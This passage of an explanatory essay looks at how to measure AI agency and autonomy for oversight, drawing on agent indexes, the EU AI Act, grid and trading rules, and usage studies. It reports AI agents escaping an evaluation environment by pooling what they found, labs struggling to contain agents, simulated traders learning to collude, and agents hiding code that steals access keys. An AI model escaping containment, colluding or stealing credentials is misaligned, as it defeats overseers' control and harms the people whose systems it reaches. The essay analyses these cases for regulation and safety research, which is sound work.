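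But expected impact, unlike a patient's temperature, might depend on what the assessor knows. If "expected" means what an assessor has reason to expect, the agents had more agency on the May team's evidence than on the July leaders' evidence, and sharing a report would have been enough to raise the agents' score. If it means the real chance of each outcome, agency doesn't depend on what people know, but it does depend on flaws in other companies' software. If Hugging Face had repaired the relevant flaws in June, the agents would have had less agency in July, even with the same abilities and in the same evaluation.

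OpenAI's own choices would also affect the score. It ran the evaluations with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and the technical report claims that those products' guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The number of agents also mattered. If each of 1,000 separate runs had a 0.1% chance of escaping, any one would look safe, but the chance of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The real agents worked together, and OpenAI says that sharing discoveries let them do far more than any one of them might have done alone. Each agent's possible impact therefore depended on how many others were running.

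The incident therefore does not refute a definition based on expected impact, but it does not help that definition answer the argument from changed surroundings. It also creates a difficulty for critics, who tend to treat sealing a system off as a change to its surroundings alone, because whether a seal holds depends partly on the skill of the system behind it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

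Skill at escaping belongs to the system, and an agent that never escaped could have just as much of it. Defenders of including impact could therefore count this skill toward agency without making agency depend on other people's choices. But the skill is an ability to find new ways to reach a goal when the usual ones fail, which is close to what Shavit and colleagues already grade as adaptability. An agent could also show it by escaping into an empty network where it changed almost nothing.

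## Whether oversight needs one measure or two

People who oversee AI systems have to decide which ones to inspect and how closely, even though researchers disagree about what agency is. The approaches they can use each miss different systems. Some tests combine what a system can affect with how it works, others rate the two separately, and some laws depend almost entirely on effects.

### Two editions of an index

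*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition of a public, MIT-hosted database of AI agents. The team selected systems using Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, so directness of impact counted towards admission. They asked whether each system had meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which could talk with users and search the web, rather than scoring each characteristic. With a few exceptions, they also wanted systems that were already available and could handle a wide variety of tasks.

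The first edition of the AI Agent Index counted the directness of a system's impact but not its magnitude. Sixty-seven systems qualified by the end of 2024. Fifty of them specialised in software engineering or in operating computers, and 18 came from academic projects. Casper and colleagues left out products from IBM and the call-centre company Talkdesk because they saw too little difference in agency from ChatGPT-4o. The number of customers these products served did not matter, so a research program with few users could qualify when a widely used product did not.

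Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, listed agency and impact as separate criteria. They considered 95 candidates and accepted 30, using these tests:

| Group | What a system needed |
|---|---|
| Agency (all four) | Ability to do most of a task by itself; at least three tool uses in pursuit of a broad goal without step-by-step instructions; write access to a computer and a choice of tools; ability to adapt to new tasks |
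| Impact (any one) | At least 10,000 web searches, or 20,000 GitHub stars for open-source projects; a developer worth at least $1 billion; a developer that belongs to certain industry groups or has signed certain safety commitments |
| Practicality (all three) | Public availability; little need for set-up; usefulness for general tasks |

Staufer and colleagues' impact criteria mostly measure prominence. A start-up's agent passes the impact test on the day investors value the company at $1 billion, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. Because the criteria for impact are separate from those for agency, the new valuation doesn't make the agent count as more agentic. But an agent from an obscure firm could fail the impact test no matter how much damage it was able to do.

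The separation is also incomplete, because the agency criteria include "substantial changes" to the environment, which is a matter of magnitude. But in practice Staufer and colleagues check only for write access and a choice of tools, so an agent that tidies one person's files could meet the criteria as easily as one that runs a company's accounts.

Both editions would leave out Power Peg and the Granada relay because neither can take on new tasks. The second also leaves out systems that companies use only internally, so it would have omitted the agents in the Hugging Face incident. These exclusions are reasonable for a guide to products on the market, but they would make the index a poor list of the most dangerous systems.

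### Scoring autonomy from code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) treat impact and oversight as two parts of autonomy, which they define as a system's ability to carry out decisions without human oversight. They set aside the broader idea of agenticness and don't claim to measure agency, but their method is an example of a measure that includes both how independently a system works and what it can affect.

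They read a system's code without running it, which costs less than a live test and avoids the risk that the system will do harm during the test. They tried this on ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Three researchers gave each application a lower, middle or higher rating on five attributes, the first two for impact and the others for oversight:

- Actions range from conversation only, through tools for specific purposes, to running any code.
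- The environment ranges from tightly limited access, through a software container that shields the host computer, to free access to both the computer and the internet.
- Orchestration ranges from a fixed sequence of interactions between agents to one with no set end.
- Human involvement ranges from consulting the user at every step to never consulting the user.
- Observability ranges from clear displays for users, through logs, to no record at all.

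The code often contains a setting that determines the rating. For example, if the setting for human input is "never", the application gets the higher autonomy rating on that attribute.

Eight of the ten applications got the higher rating for actions. One of them, GPT-Academic, also got the higher rating for its environment, but it always consults its user. AutoTx never consults its user but has only tools for specific purposes. Cihon and colleagues do not add up the ratings. Scoring each rating from 1 to 3 and adding them would give AutoTx and Composio the same total, 11, although Composio can run any code on an unprotected computer.

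The researchers also agreed on some attributes much more than others. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human involvement, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. Judging what an application could do was hardest, partly because developers can add their own tools. A total would combine the unreliable actions rating with the more reliable ones and hide the difference.

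Reading a system's code also reveals little about the magnitude of its impact, because the same code can run on a student's laptop or a hospital's server. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that a system's impact depends partly on whether it is used for something critical. On their scale, Power Peg, which could only send orders, would get the middle rating for actions, below a hobbyist's assistant that could run any code.

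### The EU's definition and its duties

The European Union's AI Act separates what a system is from what people use it for. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply this definition. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

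According to the guidelines, a system must be able to infer to meet the definition. The definition does not cover software that only follows rules that people wrote, such as a database program that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. Power Peg, the 2010 sell program and an ordinary overvoltage relay would therefore probably fall outside the Act.

However, the guidelines do not exclude every system with fixed rules. They include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which draw conclusions about a patient's symptoms from knowledge that doctors supplied. They also do not require a system to learn after its release, so a non-adaptive system can qualify if it infers something and does more than execute instructions.

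This boundary is hard to apply consistently. The guidelines list search methods among the techniques of AI, but their examples of software outside the definition include a chess program that searches through possible moves. They also exclude some machine-learning systems, such as one that predicts network traffic to allocate a satellite's bandwidth, because it only makes an established kind of calculation more efficient.

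Under the EU's definition, an AI system's outputs must be able to influence an environment, but the guidelines set no minimum size for the effect. A recommendation that a person considers is enough. The definition is of AI systems rather than agents, but it resembles the intermediate view of agency.

The size and kind of possible harm matter at the next stage, when the Act assigns duties. It bans some practices, imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems, and requires transparency about certain others. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists job screening, credit scoring and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. The duties it lists include risk management, automatic logging and human oversight. The Act can therefore impose heavy duties on a simple model that ranks job applicants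 and none on a far more autonomous program that plays board games.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as job screening, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

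Under the same regulation, an AI system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Whether it performs one helps decide whether it is high-risk. A system intended only to improve performance does not qualify, even if it learns and acts by itself. The regulation also lists agentic AI under "other emerging AI technologies" in its technology codes for the bodies that check high-risk systems. The code describes which technologies a body is competent to assess, and does not make a system high-risk.

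The Act's two stages work well for systems that meet its definition. But a system that fails the first stage never reaches the second, so the Act imposes no duties for a fixed-rule controller, however many people depend on it, and other laws have to cover it.

### Trading and grid rules

The EU's 2014 directive on financial markets, known as MiFID II, covers trading in which an algorithm decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of orders, with limited or no human intervention. Firms that trade this way must set limits on their systems and prevent them from sending erroneous orders or contributing to a disorderly market. Another regulation requires these firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once in an emergency.

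These rules apply equally to a program that learns and one that never changes. They depend on human intervention, which is close to directness, but not on whether the program has a goal. If Knight Capital had run Power Peg in the EU under these rules, it could not have avoided them by showing that Power Peg was too simple to be an agent.

North America's cybersecurity standards for the power grid go further and rate control systems by impact alone. In 2013 US regulators approved a version that rates each system low, medium or high by its effect on the reliable operation of the grid, according to a notice on govinfo, the US government's document service. *CIP low impact from the ground up*, a guide from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee the grid, lists major control centres as high impact. Large substations, large generators and the larger of the remaining control centres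 rate medium, and everything else the standards cover rates low.

NERC's *CIP-002-8*, a later version of the standard, includes simple automation. It tells grid companies to consider remedial action schemes, which detect conditions that engineers have specified and respond automatically. An attacker who took over such a scheme could do the same damage whether or not it was an agent, so the standard doesn't need to distinguish agents from other systems.

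Rating a place on the grid, rather than the controller installed there, also avoids the difficulty about changed surroundings. If engineers move a controller from a small substation to a large one, the rating that applies to it may rise, but this doesn't mean the controller itself has changed.

But a rating based only on impact gives little guidance about how to supervise a system. An inspector can't use it to judge whether last year's tests are still valid, which depends on whether the system has learned anything since. Rating sites one at a time can also miss a danger that they share, as with Spain's relays. ReliabilityFirst notes that a great many sites have low ratings, and a fault common to all of them could matter more than any single rating indicates.

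### Risk and autonomy in actual use

If greater autonomy nearly always came with greater risk, a regulator could save effort by measuring only one of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) rates both and gives some evidence on whether they rise together. Most accounts treat autonomy as only one part of agency, and the study's risk rating covers only possible harm, not all impact. Even so, the two ratings are close to the ones an overseer would have to combine or keep separate.

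Anthropic's researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from other companies' use of its Claude models. A tool call is a single use of an outside tool, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk (how much harm could follow if something went wrong) and for autonomy (how far the agent seemed to be acting independently instead of following explicit instructions). The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the ratings in each group. These are some of the groups with the highest risk or autonomy:

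| What the agent was doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that a computer system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Averaging the two ratings would give the system checks 4.55 and the movement of chemicals 3.85. An inspector who followed the average would look at the routine checks first, although a mistake with sodium could start a fire.

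Across all the groups, most actions had low risk, while autonomy varied much more widely, so high autonomy usually didn't indicate high risk. Few groups scored high on both, but this doesn't show that high autonomy makes high risk less likely. If 10% of groups were high in risk and 30% were high in autonomy, only 3% would be expected to be high in both even if the ratings were unrelated.

Risk and autonomy have a correlation of about −0.47 in the ten examples that Anthropic lists. That figure means little because Anthropic chose the examples for scoring high on one rating or the other, which tends to produce a negative correlation even between unrelated ratings.

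The study has other limits. The same model made both ratings, so a single misreading of a situation could affect both. The researchers often could not tell real activity from tests, and they believe many of the riskiest groups were security evaluations. The model also rated each call separately, so harmless-looking steps towards a serious result could each get a low risk score.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic found that Claude tended to identify human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in this sample.

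Anthropic's data on its programming agent, Claude Code, show why an overseer should not judge human control by approvals alone. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. A measure that counted only approvals would record this as a loss of control, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

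### Dangers that need several properties at once

A defender of a single measure can reply that the worst dangers need several properties together, so measuring each one alone fails to capture those dangers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, define agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. They fear that combining it with superhuman intelligence could lead people to lose control of AI permanently. On this account, the danger requires goals, intelligence and the power to act. A system without goals would have no reason to resist people, one without much intelligence would probably fail, and one without any means of acting could not carry out its plans.

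The three properties are distinct, even though the danger requires all of them. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat, and firefighters treat these separately because removing any one puts the fire out. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest restricting an AI's knowledge to one field, narrowing its range of actions, or preventing it from planning far ahead. To choose well among these, a developer has to know how much of each property the system has.

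An overseer who relies on a single score can also miss how close a system is to being dangerous. Suppose the overseer rates each of the three properties from 0 to 1 and multiplies the ratings, so that a system missing any property scores zero. A system with 0.9 for goals, 0.9 for intelligence and 0.1 for power to act scores 0.081, and one with 0.43 for each scores about 0.080. If their owners then give both systems wide access to the internet and raise their power to act to 0.9, the first system's score rises to 0.729 and the second's to about 0.17. The overseer should have been much more careful about allowing the first system this access, but could not have known that from the original scores.

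Developers can often change one property without changing the others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a developer can decide how much autonomy to give an agent, regardless of its capability. For example, a company could require a very capable system to ask permission before acting. This would reduce the system's autonomy without changing its capability, but a combined score would not show which had changed.

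Bengio and colleagues' main proposal also depends on distinguishing agency from impact. They want to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities but have no goals in the world. They hope it would greatly speed up research, including in medicine, so they expect a non-agentic system to have a very large impact. They also worry that its predictions could change events, for instance by influencing an election it was asked to forecast. One of their safeguards is to have it predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on the world.

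Defenders of including impact in the definition of agency can answer that the Scientist AI's impact would be indirect, since people would have to act on its explanations. They can then still count directness as part of agency, but they concede that the magnitude of impact can vary separately from directness.

Other dangers can arise from systems with fewer of these properties. Knight Capital's losses and the Iberian blackout involved powerful systems that followed fixed rules and were not very intelligent, while the simulated traders learned to collude without unusual power over the market. A regulator worried about losing control of AI might inspect only systems that score high on every property. One who also wanted to prevent accidents like Knight's would have to inspect any system that scored high on impact, whatever its other scores. Both rules give a yes or no, as a single measure would,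 but the regulator needs separate scores to apply either one.
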